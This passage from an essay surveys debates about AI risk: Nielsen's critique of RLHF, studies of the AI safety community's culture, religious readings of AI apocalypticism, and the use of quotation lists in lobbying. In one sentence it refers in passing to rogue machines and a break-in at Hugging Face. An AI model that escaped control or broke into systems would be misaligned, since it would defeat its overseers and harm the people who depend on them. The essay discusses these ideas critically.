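Nielsen argues, more provocatively, that much work on alignment has made things worse. His main evidence is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. Paul Christiano, who worried about AI risk, began developing it in the mid-2010s. It made chatbots polite enough to sell, and the success of ChatGPT then set off a race. Nielsen says the market supplies this sort of alignment anyway because customers want it, but does not supply other parts of safety, such as better government or defences against new viruses. He adds that he has "never so desperately hoped" to be wrong.

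He is persuasive about the goal. A machine that obeys its owner perfectly is only as safe as its owner, and Vassar, who thought the right values would be enough, said little about whose values they should be. The claim that alignment work does net harm is much weaker, because it depends on how much the method hastened the race and how much it reduced the danger from each model, and he measures neither. He also played down rogue machines, partly because he feared that people who find them implausible would dismiss the whole subject. That reason is weaker now, because fewer people find them implausible after the break-in at Hugging Face.

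### The community and its apocalyptic style

Some scholars have studied the people who hold these views rather than the views themselves. In "Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety" (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe a community that grew out of existential risk studies, longtermism and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. They examined the community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, which all support one another. A student might read a forum, follow its career advice, win a prize for an essay on a question that forum members consider important, and then take a job at an AI company or a government office.

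This explains how ideas from one mailing list could spread so widely in 25 years. It is also a reason to discount some of the agreement within the field, since people who learned the subject from the same few websites did not form their views independently, though that does not mean they are wrong. Most sciences also train students on shared texts and reward them for working on approved questions. But a chemist's experiments can show that his teachers were wrong, and until about 2022 AI safety had few experiments that could do the same.

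Rees likened belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture, when some Christians expect to be taken up to heaven, as Burden et al. recall. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, developed the comparison with religion in detail. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) summarises what he calls Apocalyptic AI. Its believers divide the world into mind and body and feel trapped in slow, mortal brains. They expect to enter a glorious new world of computation by moving their minds into machines. Geraci argues that this belief borrows its structure from Jewish and Christian texts such as the Book of Revelation.

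Geraci based the pattern on the books of Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and it fits them. It also fits Yudkowsky at twenty, when he announced a "great and transcendent birth", but it fits the warnings badly. In Revelation the faithful are saved and the outcome is certain, whereas in Yudkowsky's later writing and in Vassar's everybody dies, and the prophecy is meant to prevent that. Geraci and Robinson mention Warwick and Vinge only in a note, as side contributors. Beth Singler, another contributor to the symposium, gets closer to the connection when she argues that anxiety lies behind both the hope and the fear.

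Geraci's claim also needs evidence of influence. Moravec did not cite Revelation, and a likeness between two stories about the end of the world proves little. Geraci can reply that anyone who grows up in America absorbs the Christian story without needing to look it up. Syed Mustafa Ali criticises Geraci for leaving out race and colonialism, which would also affect whose world people imagine ending.

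### Quotation lists as a campaign tool

The lists of quotations have changed purpose since the "AGI Quotes" thread opened in 2011. Its contributors mostly collected quotations for one another. ControlAI, which lobbies politicians to restrict superintelligence, collects them for people who have never thought about the subject. It dates each quotation to the month and links to its source, so its list is much better documented than the popular ones. The list starts with the heads of the AI companies, and Yudkowsky appears much further down, among the researchers, with remarks from 2022.

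Citing Butler or Good can show that the idea is old. Altman's statements are useful because he runs OpenAI, so warning about AI goes against his own interest. Asked in October 2025 whether he still thought superintelligence was the greatest threat to mankind's existence, he answered "Yes". A politician who has no opinion about orthogonality can understand a manufacturer's warning that its product may kill people.

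Critics who suspect hype can also use the same quotation, because a product that might end the world must be very powerful and is perhaps a good investment. Altman himself joked in 2015 that AI would probably wipe out humanity but that people would build some "great companies" first. His words alone cannot show which reading is right, and what he does when caution costs him money is better evidence.

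The list also makes agreement look wider than it is. The 2023 sentence appears separately under Altman, Hassabis, Sutskever and Gates, so readers see the same statement four times. Some of the people quoted are not worried in the way a quick reader would assume. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, says that we should "prepare for, but not fear" the succession from humanity to AI, which is roughly Moravec's view. The list also quotes Sacks, who called AGI "a potential successor species" in 2023 but three years later was the best-known opponent of the laws that such lists are meant to promote.
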